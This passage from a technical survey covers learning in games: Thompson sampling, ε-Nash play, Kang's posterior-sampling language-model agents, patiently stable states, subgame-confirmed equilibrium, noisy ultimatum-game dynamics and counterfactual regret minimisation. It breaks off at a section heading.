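This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which one option is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, one of *n* others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With *n* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent that discounts future rewards enough always takes the known option and loses 1 over 100 rounds compared with the best option. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 options on average before finding the best one, and loses about 50.

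### Why Thompson sampling comes close to optimal

A policy *π* is asymptotically optimal in mean if, in every environment *μ* in the class,

𝔼[*V*\*_μ(*h*ₜ) − *V*^π_μ(*h*ₜ)] → 0 as *t* → ∞,

where *h*ₜ is the history up to round *t*, *V*\* is the highest attainable value from there, and *V*^π is the value of continuing with *π*. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. If an early mistake has led to zero reward forever, every policy is optimal from then on.

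The thesis proves that Thompson sampling has this property in any countable class of environments, as long as the agent's prior gives each of them some weight. The reason is easiest to see without chance events. When the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, the rewards are lower than predicted, so that environment loses weight. An environment that is too pessimistic may predict correctly as long as the agent acts optimally for it. But the agent sometimes draws a better environment, earns more than the pessimistic one predicts, and learns that the pessimistic one was wrong.

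With chance events, a disappointing reward might just be bad luck, so the full proof takes a different route:

1. The agent's beliefs settle down, and the weight on the true environment *μ* does not fall to zero. Eventually, nearly all the weight is on a finite number of candidates, each with a weight of at least some positive number *w*.
2. Bayesian predictions converge along the path of play, so nearly all the weight is on candidates that almost agree with *μ* about what will happen if the agent continues Thompson sampling.
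3. Thompson sampling includes every candidate's optimal policy. Over the next horizon, the agent follows a given candidate's policy with probability at least *w*², because it may have to draw that candidate twice in a row. If two environments disagree by *D* about what this policy would lead to, they disagree by at least *w*²*D* about Thompson sampling. With *w* = 0.1, a disagreement below 0.0001 about Thompson sampling means a disagreement below 0.01 about each candidate's policy.
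4. The value of each of these policies is therefore almost the same in *μ* as in the candidate *ρ* that the agent draws, say within *η*.

Now write *π*_μ and *π*_ρ for the optimal policies in the two environments. Then

*V*_μ(*π*_μ) ≤ *V*_ρ(*π*_μ) + *η* ≤ *V*_ρ(*π*_ρ) + *η* ≤ *V*_μ(*π*_ρ) + 2*η*.

The middle inequality holds because *π*_ρ is the best policy in *ρ*. So the agent's policy is within 2*η* of the best policy in the true environment.

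The third step extends on-policy learning to alternative policies, but only to those that are optimal in some environment the agent still considers plausible. It gives no information about histories that none of these policies reaches.

The equilibrium theorem then follows. Thompson sampling is computable with the oracle, so an environment containing other Thompson samplers belongs to the class, and each agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the shortfall is at least ε is no more than the expected shortfall divided by ε. If each agent's expected shortfall has fallen to 0.001, an agent fails to play a 0.05-best response with probability at most 2%, and two agents both play one with probability at least 96%.

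The agents may still make bad moves infinitely often. In another example from the thesis, the agent believes a better path might open at some unknown time, but it never does. The agent can never rule out that the path has opened since it last looked, so it never stops checking, although the checks must become rarer. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up at least 0.045 of value partway through each failed check.

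### What an ε-best response leaves open

Take an optimal policy and change its plan in one branch of the game, meaning one history and everything that can follow it. Suppose the agent's own play reaches this branch with probability *p*. The change matters only when play gets there, so the expected loss is

*p* · *d* · *g*,

where *d* is the fraction of the total discounted value still to come when play reaches the branch, and *g* is the value that the changed plan gives up there. Both are at most 1, so the loss is at most *p*. If *p* is less than ε, the policy is still an ε-best response whatever it does in the branch.

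For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the branch begins immediately, so *d* is close to 1. An agent that reaches the branch half the time can give up only about 0.02 there. An agent that reaches it one time in fifty can give up half of the maximum possible value, and one that reaches it less than one time in a hundred can give up all of it.

The theorem holds for every positive ε, so the agents eventually plan well for any branch that keeps a fixed positive probability of coming next. They may never plan well for a branch whose probability is zero or shrinks as fast as their losses. Discounting also gives less weight to plans for the distant future, but this matters less because the theorem applies again when those rounds come closer.

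The ε-best-response condition does limit which branches an agent can choose to avoid. If the incumbent would accommodate, an entrant that stays Out gives up a payoff of 1, so Out is not an ε-best response for small ε. The entrant must therefore be right about whether going In is worthwhile. But a plan to fight still doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff while the entrant stays Out.

This gives three levels of guarantee, which differ in what they rule out in the entry game:

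| Agents | What they know at the start | What they reach | Can the entrant stay Out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal learners with a grain of truth | Neither the game nor the others' strategies | Subjective equilibrium | Yes, even if the incumbent would accommodate |
| Thompson samplers | Neither the game nor the others' strategies | ε-Nash play on realised histories | Only if the incumbent would be likely enough to fight |
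| Informed agents | The game and the others' strategies | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | No |

To get from the first row to the second, the agents must change their behaviour by sometimes acting on hypotheses they consider unlikely. Getting from the second row to the third requires knowing what would happen in branches that play does not reach. The theorem about Thompson samplers does not rule out an incumbent that would fight entry, although in practice an exploring entrant might give the incumbent a chance to learn that fighting is a mistake.

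### Could learning agents do better?

On a more optimistic view, the learning theorem can be extended to subgame-perfect equilibria and even to proper equilibria. Proper equilibrium is a stricter version of trembling-hand perfection in which players make mistakes that greatly reduce their own payoff much less often than smaller ones.

No learner can guarantee this in the class of environments that Leike and colleagues use, because the class always contains environments that differ only after histories that play has not reached. Making deliberate mistakes would not help, since a single unending game still passes through only one history of each length.

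An extension would therefore need more structure. The game could have a limited number of recurring situations, so that agents could learn about each one if their mistakes led to it often enough. Or the agents could know some of the rules, such as their own payoffs.

We could also weaken the goal and require only that each agent's plan be optimal after every history according to its own beliefs. A Bayesian agent can do this without exploring. But an incumbent that wrongly believes fighting is profitable would plan to fight, so this weaker goal is not subgame perfection in the actual game.

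A separate reason to doubt that reflective oracles are a good model of real agents is that many such oracles exist, and the theorems assume that all the agents use the same one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to choose the same side as the other. One oracle sends both to the left, another sends both to the right, and a third makes both toss a coin. If the drivers use different oracles, they may collide. A shared oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, whereas real drivers need a convention or some way to negotiate to settle on one.

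Wyeth and colleagues agree that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for people, although they suggest it might suit people who share a culture. This problem affects both informed and learning agents, so solving it would not remove the difference between them.

### Language models that sample and respond

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies similar ideas to agents built on language models. Kang argues that these models behave more like samplers from their own beliefs than like maximisers of expected payoff. Under the proposed rule, posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR), an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and plays a best response to it. This is a form of Thompson sampling for repeated games in which every player sees every move.

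An agent that responds to one hypothesis drawn from its beliefs, instead of to its full beliefs, loses at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, this bound is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. At 99% and 1% the bound is about 0.02, and the loss disappears as the agent becomes certain.

Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually plays approximate best responses to them along the path of play. The main theorem assumes that payoffs are known and that the agents' priors contain a grain of truth. It also excludes games such as matching pennies, where a player does worse if its opponent foresees its move than if it randomises. Under these conditions, the continuation of play eventually stays close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1.

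As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the guarantee covers only realised play. Kang notes that the agents' hypotheses may still differ about histories that play never reaches.

To prove that PS-BR agents meet the definition, Kang assumes that each agent considers a finite menu of opponent strategies that includes the true one, and that actual play provides steady evidence against every wrong one. Every strategy on the menu must also give every action at least some fixed probability *ν* after every history. This last condition is hard to satisfy when all the players use PS-BR. Because their true strategies are on the menus, each player must keep taking every action with probability at least *ν*, but a player that does this cannot approach an exact best response unless all its actions become almost equally good. If the players make occasional random mistakes instead, we should expect convergence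 only up to an error that depends on *ν* and on how much the mistakes lower their payoffs.

A second theorem covers players that do not know their payoffs and see only their own noisy rewards. Each player also has a finite set of possible payoff tables that includes the true one, and knows what kind of noise to expect. Actual play must again provide steady evidence against every wrong table. Kang also assumes that the other players' private rewards eventually stop affecting predictions of their moves.

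The theorem requires steady evidence, which excludes cases like the entrant that never goes In, so it does not show that agents can learn payoffs they never experience.

Kang tested the rule with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies of the model played each other for 200 rounds in five games, with 20 matches per setting. One game was a prisoner's dilemma. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Promo is about firms that take turns running price promotions. In Samaritan, a helper supports someone who may stop working, and in Lemons, a buyer cannot tell in advance whether a seller's goods are bad.

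Kang compared PS-BR, which looked 20 rounds ahead, with the plain model and with social chain of thought (SCoT), a prompt that asks the model to predict the opponent's next move and then respond. The scores are the percentage of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players' moves fitted an equilibrium. Any equilibrium counted in some tests, but in others only one cooperative equilibrium did, and the prompts told each agent to "strongly expect the opponent to play" it.

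| Game | Any equilibrium, SCoT | Any equilibrium, PS-BR | Chosen equilibrium, PS-BR | Chosen equilibrium, PS-BR, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 98.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Promo | 100 | 100 | 94.8 | 71.0 |
| Samaritan | 100 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 81.0 |
| Lemons | 100 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 73.8 |

The plain model scored between 0 and 64.5 when any equilibrium counted. When only the chosen equilibrium counted and payoffs were known, it scored 0 in every game. SCoT also scored 0 on the chosen equilibrium in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored 100. That exception is odd because a player that cares only about the current round should defect, which yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. The model apparently did not compute the one-round best response that SCoT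 should compute in theory.

When the payoffs were unknown, the noise was large enough that a single comparison of the two closest payoffs would rank them wrongly about 24% of the time. Under this condition, SCoT scored 0 on the chosen equilibrium in all five games, and the plain model scored 5 in Samaritan and 0 in the other four.

The PS-BR agents had considerable help with the unknown payoffs because their menu allowed nine possible values for each combination of moves, spread evenly around the true one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives 9⁴ = 6,561 possible payoff tables for each player. If both players settle into cooperation, tables that differ only in the payoffs from mutual defection still fit the data equally well. The experiment therefore does not meet the theorem's requirement of steady evidence when play settles down, even though PS-BR often kept to the chosen path.

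These scores also cover only the moves the agents made. In the chosen equilibrium for Promo, the firms punish a deviation with two rounds of price war, but neither has to start one if both keep taking turns. The agents' expectation of punishment came from the prompts, and high scores do not show whether the agents would have carried it out.

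## How far exploration reaches

A Thompson sampler explores because it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. A player can also explore deliberately, by accepting a lower payoff now to learn something it can use later. Economists have worked out that rational, patient players explore enough to learn what follows their own deviations, but not always enough to learn what happens after two players deviate.

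### What one experiment is worth

Suppose an entrant believes that the incumbent always fights with probability *q* and always accommodates otherwise. The entrant faces the same choice in every round, and each round of delay multiplies a payoff by *δ*. Going In once settles the matter. If the incumbent accommodates, the entrant goes In forever, which is worth 1/(1 − *δ*). If the incumbent fights, the entrant loses 1 and stays Out from then on. Going In is therefore worth

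(1 − *q*)/(1 − *δ*) − *q*,

which is positive exactly when *q* is below 1/(2 − *δ*).

An entrant that cares only about the current round (*δ* = 0) goes In if *q* is below 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.91 with *δ* = 0.9 and about 0.99 with *δ* = 0.99. An entrant that is 80% sure of a fight and has *δ* = 0.9 expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 = 1.2 from trying, so it goes In straight away.

This calculation assumes that the entrant can use what it learns in the very next round. Suppose instead that it gets the same choice in each later round only with probability *r*. A peaceful reply is then worth 1 now and *v* = *δr*/(1 − *δ*) later, and the threshold becomes

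(1 + *v*)/(2 + *v*).

With *δ* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.01, this threshold is 0.52, barely above the threshold for an entrant with no patience. The entrant that is 80% sure of a fight now stays Out. Patience makes a player explore only if it expects to face the same choice again soon enough.

### Long lives and patience

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, modelled players who decide for themselves how much to explore. In each period, players from large populations meet at random and play a fixed game. Each player sees what happens in its own matches, but not what its opponents would have done in parts of the game that play did not reach. It starts with a prior that rules out no pattern of play and maximises its discounted payoff over a lifetime of fixed length, after which a new player replaces it.

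In a steady state, the share of each population that uses each strategy stays constant, although individuals keep learning. Players assume that they face a fixed mix of opponents, which is correct in a steady state.

As players' lives become long, the steady states approach self-confirming equilibria, which can be heterogeneous because players in the same role may have had different experiences. Long lives alone do not guarantee more than this, because an impatient player may never try an action that looks bad, however many periods remain. If players then also become more and more patient, the limits are Nash equilibria, because a patient player with a profitable deviation tries it often enough to learn that it is profitable.

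Fudenberg and Levine later called these limits patiently stable states. Their review *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) notes that their 1993 paper left open whether patient players explore enough to rule out outcomes that are not subgame perfect. Nash equilibrium requires players to know what would happen if they deviated, and a player on the path of play can learn this by deviating. Subgame perfection also depends on what happens after several players have deviated, which no single player can bring about.

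In very short games, patient learning still leads to the subgame-perfect path of play. Suppose the firms in the entry game know their own payoffs. Either reply to an entrant ends the game, so the incumbent has nothing to gain from experimenting and accommodates. Patient entrants try entering, meet no resistance, and keep entering. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, prove a general version for games in which players see all earlier moves. If such a game lasts at most two moves and has no chance events and no ties between a player's payoffs from different moves, patient learning leads only to the subgame-perfect path.

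### Two deviations in one episode

Now take a longer game, which players repeat in separate episodes, and suppose that a certain subgame begins only after two players have both deviated. Let each player explore with probability 1/*t* in episode *t*, independently of the other. Exploration then becomes rarer but never stops. The expected number of times that one player explores is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

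which grows without limit. It reaches about 9.8 after 10,000 episodes and 14.4 after a million.

The probability that both players explore in the same episode is 1/*t*², and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

is only π²/6, or about 1.6. The first episode alone contributes 1 to this total, because both players are certain to explore in it. After episode 100, the expected number of double deviations in the whole infinite future is about 0.01. So every single deviation recurs forever, while the subgame that needs two of them gets a visit or two at the beginning and then, almost certainly, no more.

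Double deviations never stop if exploration decays more slowly. If each player explores with probability 1/√*t* in episode *t*, both explore together with probability 1/*t*. By episode 10,000, the players can expect about ten double deviations, and each player will have explored about 200 times. But three deviations in one episode have probability 1/*t*^1.5 and happen only about 2.6 times in total. To keep reaching a subgame that lies *k* deviations away, the players must explore with probability *t*^(−1/*k*) or more. For *k* = 4, each player must still explore in at least one of every ten episodes around episode 10,000.

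The second player could instead count only the episodes in which it gets to move, and explore with probability 1/*n* on its *n*th turn. It would then explore forever even if the first player explores at rate 1/*t*, but progress would be very slow. After a million episodes, the second player would have had about 14 turns and explored on about three of them.

According to Fudenberg and Levine's review, Fudenberg and Kreps found conditions under which players try every action infinitely often. In games where everyone sees every move, these conditions leave only the backward-induction outcome. But Fudenberg and Kreps doubted that players who seldom get to move would explore that much.

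### The river and the lightning

*Superstition and Rational Learning* gives a reason for this doubt. Players who can move only after someone else deviates have few chances to use what they learn, so even patient ones may not explore at all.

Its main example comes from the Code of Hammurabi. The code's second law required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If the accused sank, the accuser took the accused's house. If the accused escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawmakers needed such an elaborate procedure. If people would believe this, the authorities could have told them that lightning strikes criminals dead, and saved the cost of witnesses and judges.

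In their game, a suspect first chooses whether to commit a crime. If there is a crime, an accuser either names the real criminal or falsely accuses somebody else. The accused, guilty or not, goes into the river and drowns with probability *p*. If the accused survives, the accuser is punished.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, a punishment lowers a payoff by 10, a crime is worth 2 to the suspect, and a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser. If accusers tell the truth, a suspect who commits a crime gets 2 − 5 = −3 on average, so suspects do better to commit none. An accuser expects −5 from telling the truth and would average 2 − 5 = −3 from lying, because an innocent person drowns as often as a guilty one. But an accuser who believes that the innocent never drown expects 2 − 10 = −8 from lying, and so tells the truth.

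Suppose everyone grows up believing in both the river and the lightning. Young people are patient, so they commit a few crimes to see what happens. They learn that lightning strikes criminals no more often than other people, and a law that relies on lightning stops working. Under the river law, they learn that accusers name them and that crime leaves them worse off, so they stop. Crimes then become rare, and an accuser who tries a false accusation may wait most of a lifetime for another chance to use what they learned. Accusers therefore do not experiment, and the belief about the river survives.

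The river also matters because it makes the result of lying uncertain. In a version without it, truthful accusers always get the criminal punished and never face punishment themselves. Accusers in this version know they would gain by lying, so they lie when a crime occurs. Patient suspects learn this and commit crimes.

### Subgame-confirmed equilibrium

Fudenberg and Levine turn this into an equilibrium concept. A subgame-confirmed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which play is also self-confirming in every subgame that begins immediately after a single deviation from the equilibrium path. Players are then right about what they would see in such a subgame, but can be wrong about anything that takes a further deviation to discover.

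For example, in a three-player game, each player in turn can pass or drop, and dropping ends the game. If a player drops, that player gets 1 and the others get 0. If all three pass, everyone gets 2. Player 3 prefers 2 to 1 and passes, so by backward induction all three pass. But if player 2 believes that player 3 would drop, player 2 plans to drop. Player 1 correctly expects this and drops at once, so player 3 never moves. Only player 2 is wrong, but player 1 gets 1 instead of 2, and the other two get 0 instead of 2.

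Player 2 gains 1 by passing instead of dropping if player 3 also passes, and loses 1 if player 3 drops. The entrant faces the same stakes, so the same thresholds apply. When *δ* is 0.9 and player 2 is 80% sure that player 3 would drop, player 2 would experiment if it moved in every round but not if it moved in one round out of a hundred.

More patience would help if *r* stayed the same. With *r* = 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.52 to 0.67 when *δ* is 0.99, and to 0.92 when *δ* is 0.999. But in the steady-state model, *r* depends on how often player 1 experiments. For any given level of patience, player 1 spends a smaller share of its life experimenting as lives get longer, so *r* shrinks towards zero. Since the model takes lives to infinity first and patience second, player 2's chances to move always become too rare.

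The main theorem covers games in which players see all earlier moves and nobody moves more than once per play. It also excludes certain ties and most randomising. For every subgame-confirmed equilibrium of such a game, some patiently stable state has the same path of play. The proof chooses priors that support the false belief, so the theorem shows only that patient learners can keep such a belief. Someone who starts out thinking that the river might be impartial could learn that it is. The players know only their own payoffs. If player 2 knew player 3's payoffs and trusted player 3 to act on them, player 2 would pass without needing any experience.

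The theorem also shows that the good result for the entry game depends on known payoffs. Suppose the incumbent does not know whether accommodating would give it 1 or −2. Accommodating always gives 1, but the incumbent is nearly certain that it gives −2, so it plans to fight, which gives −1. The incumbent can discover its mistake only if the entrant goes In and the incumbent then accommodates, which takes two deviations. By the theorem, entrants can therefore stay Out in a patiently stable state, even though every firm is patient and explores whenever it is worthwhile.

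Events outside the model can destroy a belief like this. If some people commit crimes whatever the consequences, accusers get to move more often, and sufficiently patient ones will start to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine find that for any level of patience, the false belief survives if such crimes are rare enough. It also survives only if accusers can't control when they get to move. A doctor who murders his wife and blames a stranger violates this condition, because he can make false accusations whenever he likes.

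### Which refinements learning supports

Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium besides subgame perfection, usually by asking what rational players should infer from an unexpected move. In *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) ask which of these refinements the play of patient learners would satisfy. They use a version of the steady-state model in which players have random lifespans.

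Learning does support some of them in signalling games, where one player with private information sends a signal and another responds. The types of sender that stand to gain more from an unusual signal try it more often, so receivers who encounter it learn which types tend to send it. The resulting predictions resemble refinements that economists derived from reasoning alone in 1987.

Learning gives no such support to forward induction, the principle that a player should interpret an unexpected move as part of a sensible plan. In one game that Clark and colleagues analyse, player 1 chooses Out, In₁ or In₂, and Out gives both players 0. If player 1 chooses In₁ or In₂, player 2 then chooses L or R without knowing which of the two it was.

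| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **In₁** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **In₂** | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

In₁ always gives player 1 less than Out, so it seems that no sensible player would choose it. If player 1 comes in, player 2 should then conclude that player 1 chose In₂, and should respond with L. Player 1, expecting this, should choose In₂ and get 2.

But In₁ is useful as an experiment, because both kinds of In reveal how player 2 responds. In₁ always gives player 1 a payoff of −1, while In₂ gives −5 if the response is R. If player 1 thinks that L has probability *ℓ*, In₂ has an expected payoff of 2*ℓ* − 5(1 − *ℓ*) = 7*ℓ* − 5, which is worse than −1 whenever *ℓ* is below 4/7. Player 1s who expect R therefore experiment with In₁. The player 2s who meet them do best to respond with R, so the player 1s learn to stay Out. Clark and colleagues prove that Out and R can be patiently stable.

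Here the exploration does reach player 2, who learns the truth about those who deviate. It differs from what forward induction assumes, because experimenters choose the test that loses them the least, not the move they hope will benefit them. In another example, with three players, the third keeps expecting a foolish move that the second never makes. The third player could correct this belief only through matches in which both of the others experiment.

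The feedback players get after a match can matter more than how much they explore. Clark and colleagues return to the game in which three players drop or pass, but now the players write down complete strategies at the same time and see everyone's afterwards. This version has the same table of strategies and payoffs as the original and differs only in the feedback. Player 2 now sees in every match that player 3 would have passed, without having to experiment. The only patiently stable result is that all three pass. In general, patient learners who see each other's full strategies satisfy backward induction.

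### Noise in the ultimatum game

People make unusual moves by mistake as well as by deliberate experiment. If the mistakes never stop, play keeps reaching every part of a finite game. Fudenberg and Levine conclude in their review that many reasonable learning procedures should then reach the backward induction solution in games without ties or hidden moves. But in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) describe a kind of learning that often fails to reach it, even in a game with only two moves.

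In the simulated ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide a pie of 40 units. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units from 1 to 40, and the responder has a minimum offer it will accept. If the offer is below that minimum, both get nothing. For every number from 1 to 40, there is a Nash equilibrium in which proposers offer exactly that number and responders accept no less. Only the equilibrium at 1 is subgame perfect.

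Their players do not calculate best responses. In each of two large populations, strategies that do better than average spread, and those that do worse become rarer. If *x*ᵢ is the share of proposers who offer *i*, *π*ᵢ is their average payoff and *π̄* is the average for all proposers, then *x*ᵢ changes at the rate

(1 − *κ*) · *x*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *π̄*) + *κ*(1/40 − *x*ᵢ).

The first term represents learning and is known as the replicator dynamics. The second represents noise from a fraction *κ* of players who misread the game and pick a strategy at random. Responders follow the same rule with their own noise level. Gale and colleagues started both populations with all 40 strategies equally common, tried noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1, and ran the process until it stopped changing.

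| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high, or more | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth, or less | 1 |

How much responders get depends mostly on the ratio of their noise level to the proposers'. Responders with a noise level of 0.001 still get 9 units, over a fifth of the pie, if the proposers' noise level is 0.0001.

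A responder who would refuse low offers is worse off only when it receives one. Once nearly all proposers offer 9, low offers arrive only by mistake, so there is very little pressure on responders to become less demanding. Meanwhile, noise keeps reintroducing demanding responders. If there are enough of them, proposers do worse by offering less than 9, so low offers stay rare.

Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers, because people take less care when less is at stake. Near the subgame-perfect outcome, a responder has almost nothing to lose from a mistake. When they let each side's noise depend on how much its choice mattered, the most common offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried, and the responders ended up two to four times as noisy as the proposers.

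The starting point also matters. In further runs, if all responders began by accepting any offer, the offer usually settled at 1. If both sides began at 9 or more, it settled at 9 or 10. Gale and colleagues warn against taking the exact number too seriously, because it changes with the kind of noise.

They then analysed a smaller version of the ultimatum game with the same structure as the entry game, where a high offer corresponds to staying Out and refusing a low offer corresponds to fighting. A high offer gives each side 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if the responder refuses. Proposers prefer the high offer if responders would refuse a low one more than a third of the time. Random mistakes push the refusal rate towards one half, which can keep the high offer in place if responders are more than about 5.8 times as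 noisy as proposers.

If the proposer could get 5 instead of 3 from a low offer, no ratio would be enough, because a low offer would be worth making even if responders refused half the time. The entry game is a borderline case, because the entrant is exactly indifferent if incumbents fight half the time, and any pressure on incumbents to accommodate gives it a reason to go In. If a peaceful entry gave the entrant 0.5 instead of 1, any chance of a fight above one third would keep it Out, and sufficiently noisy incumbents could deter it permanently.

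These results depend on slow adaptation. If responders always switched to the better reply, however small its advantage, a single low offer in a million would be enough to make them all accept low offers, and proposers would soon offer 1. Reaching a subgame repeatedly is therefore not enough. The learner must also respond to payoff differences that are almost zero when averaged over all its matches. Gale and colleagues expect that rare shocks would eventually move even their populations to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but too slowly to matter for existing experiments.

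### Fairness or unfinished learning

People in laboratories do not play the ultimatum game as backward induction predicts. In the first experiment, which Güth and colleagues published in 1982, the most common offer was half the money, and many later experiments also found generous offers. One explanation is that people care about fairness and would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share. If so, refusing a low offer may be their best choice, and the experiments are not evidence against subgame perfection. The other explanation is that people have not yet learned to play the game well.

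Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, designed an experiment to separate subgame perfection from fairness. They had 120 subjects divide 100 tokens, worth 5 dollars, once a day for ten days. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. In the standard version, each subject played one opponent a day and kept what they earned. In the second version, each subject played all ten opponents and received their average earnings. The third version was a tournament in which subjects also played all ten opponents, but were paid by how their score ranked among people in the same role. A low offer in the tournament does not make responders as a group any poorer, so they have no reason to resent it, and refusing it only lowers a responder's own rank.

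In the first two versions, responders demanded about 20% throughout and proposers offered around 40%. In the tournament, demands started at similar levels but fell to about 10% by the last day. Andreoni and Blanchard conclude that fairness accounts for about half of the remaining distance from subgame-perfect play, and unfinished learning for the rest. They calculated the learning share as whatever remained after removing fairness, so it may include confusion about the tournament itself. Even on the best day, at most 40% of the tournament responders in either session would accept an offer of one token or less.

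The proposers' results fit the idea that noisy responders are hard to learn from. Andreoni and Blanchard ran the experiment twice. In the first tournament, the average offer fell to 19.8% by the last day. In the second it was 49.8%, although responders' average demands were almost the same in both. But the demands varied more in the second, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points compared with 9.8 in the first, and the most profitable offer moved around much more from day to day.

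In the two versions with ordinary pay, responders' demands did not fall over the ten rounds. If these responders learned as fast as those in the tournament, they did not use what they learned to earn more, which suggests that fairness would keep demands up even after learning was complete. But ten rounds are few, and Andreoni and Blanchard call for experiments with dozens or hundreds.

Gale and colleagues object to treating fairness as a fixed preference. They argue that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where refusing a poor offer can protect a reputation or leave time to find a better deal, and that the sense of fairness comes with these habits. In an earlier bargaining experiment by Binmore and colleagues, random early conditioning led different groups to settle on different divisions. Subjects afterwards tended to describe their own group's division as fair.

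They also point to the "best shot" game, in which two people contribute to a shared good and only the larger contribution counts. Its subgame-perfect outcome gives the first player 3.7 and the second 0.4, yet people in the laboratory play it. Another Nash equilibrium reverses these payoffs, but it requires second players to refuse to contribute in at least 89% of cases. Random mistakes that push them towards refusing only half the time would undermine this equilibrium, whereas in the small ultimatum game the same kind of mistakes help sustain the high offer.

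## Methods that do reach subgame perfection, and what they must know

Computers routinely find subgame-perfect play by backward induction, which works on any finite game that has no hidden moves and is small enough to write out. It solves the entry game in two steps. Backward induction requires knowing the whole game in advance, including the payoffs, so its success is consistent with the claim that no agent learning an unknown game can guarantee good play in a subgame it never reaches.

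That claim assumes that play does not reach the subgame and that the learner cannot learn about it any other way. At least one of these assumptions is false for methods that find subgame-perfect play. Usually the program is given the rules, or it controls all the players and can steer them into any part of the game.

### Working from known rules

Backward induction needs the whole game, including every payoff, but no experience of playing it.

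Hidden moves make this harder, because a subgame may then have no equilibrium unless players randomize. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) gives an algorithm for such games. It finds every subgame and solves the ones nearest the end with an ordinary Nash equilibrium solver. It then holds those solutions fixed while it solves the larger subgames around them, working back to the start of the game. Excluding the solver's time, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

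Chess and Go are far too large for this. AlphaZero, a program that plays both at a world-class level, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook section, notes that this search needs a model of the game and the ability to restart from any point. AlphaZero therefore does not need a finished plan for every position. If an opponent makes a strange move, the program can search from the resulting position. This does not guarantee subgame-perfect play, but it gives the program information about positions that no earlier game has reached.

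### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker has too many hidden cards for simple backward induction. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), variants of which have produced some of the strongest poker programs. CFR plays a known game against itself and keeps a running total of regret for each action at each decision point. Regret is how much better an action would have done than the player's current strategy.

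In each round, CFR works out the value of every action *a* at every decision point *I*:

*v*_I(*a*) = Σ *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) · *u*ᵢ(*h*, *a*), summed over the histories *h* that the player cannot tell apart at *I*.

Here *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves that lead to *h*, and *u*ᵢ(*h*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff from taking *a* there. The value is counterfactual because it leaves out the probability that the player makes their own moves leading to *I*. CFR then adds each action's regret to that action's running total. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

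Zinkevich and colleagues show that keeping these regrets low at every decision point also keeps the player's regret for the whole game low. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

CFR need not approach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though it has the complete rules. If the other players never make the moves that lead to *I*, then *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) is zero, every action at *I* has value zero, and the regrets there stop changing.

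A small zero-sum game shows the effect. Player 1 can Stop, which gives both players 0, or Go. After Go, player 2 chooses Left or Right. Right wins 3 from player 1, while Left lets player 1 choose whether to lose 1 or 9. By backward induction, player 1 would choose to lose 1, so player 2 prefers Right, and player 1 does best to Stop.

CFR begins with random choices. In the first round, Left is worth (1 + 9)/2 = 5 to player 2 and Right is worth 3. Player 2 reaches this decision half the time, so its regret is 0.5 for Left and −0.5 for Right, and it switches to Left. In the same round, player 1 learns to Stop, and to choose the loss of 1 after Left. Left is now worth only 1 to player 2, but player 1 never plays Go again, so player 2's regrets stay the same. Player 2 therefore keeps Left as its choice, though it would get 2 less than from Right if player 1 played Go.

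The average strategies are not subgame perfect either. CFR weights each round in the average by the player's own probability of reaching the decision. Player 1 could reach its second decision only in the first round, when it was choosing at random, so its average strategy there still chooses the action that loses 9 half the time.

### Rationality in hindsight

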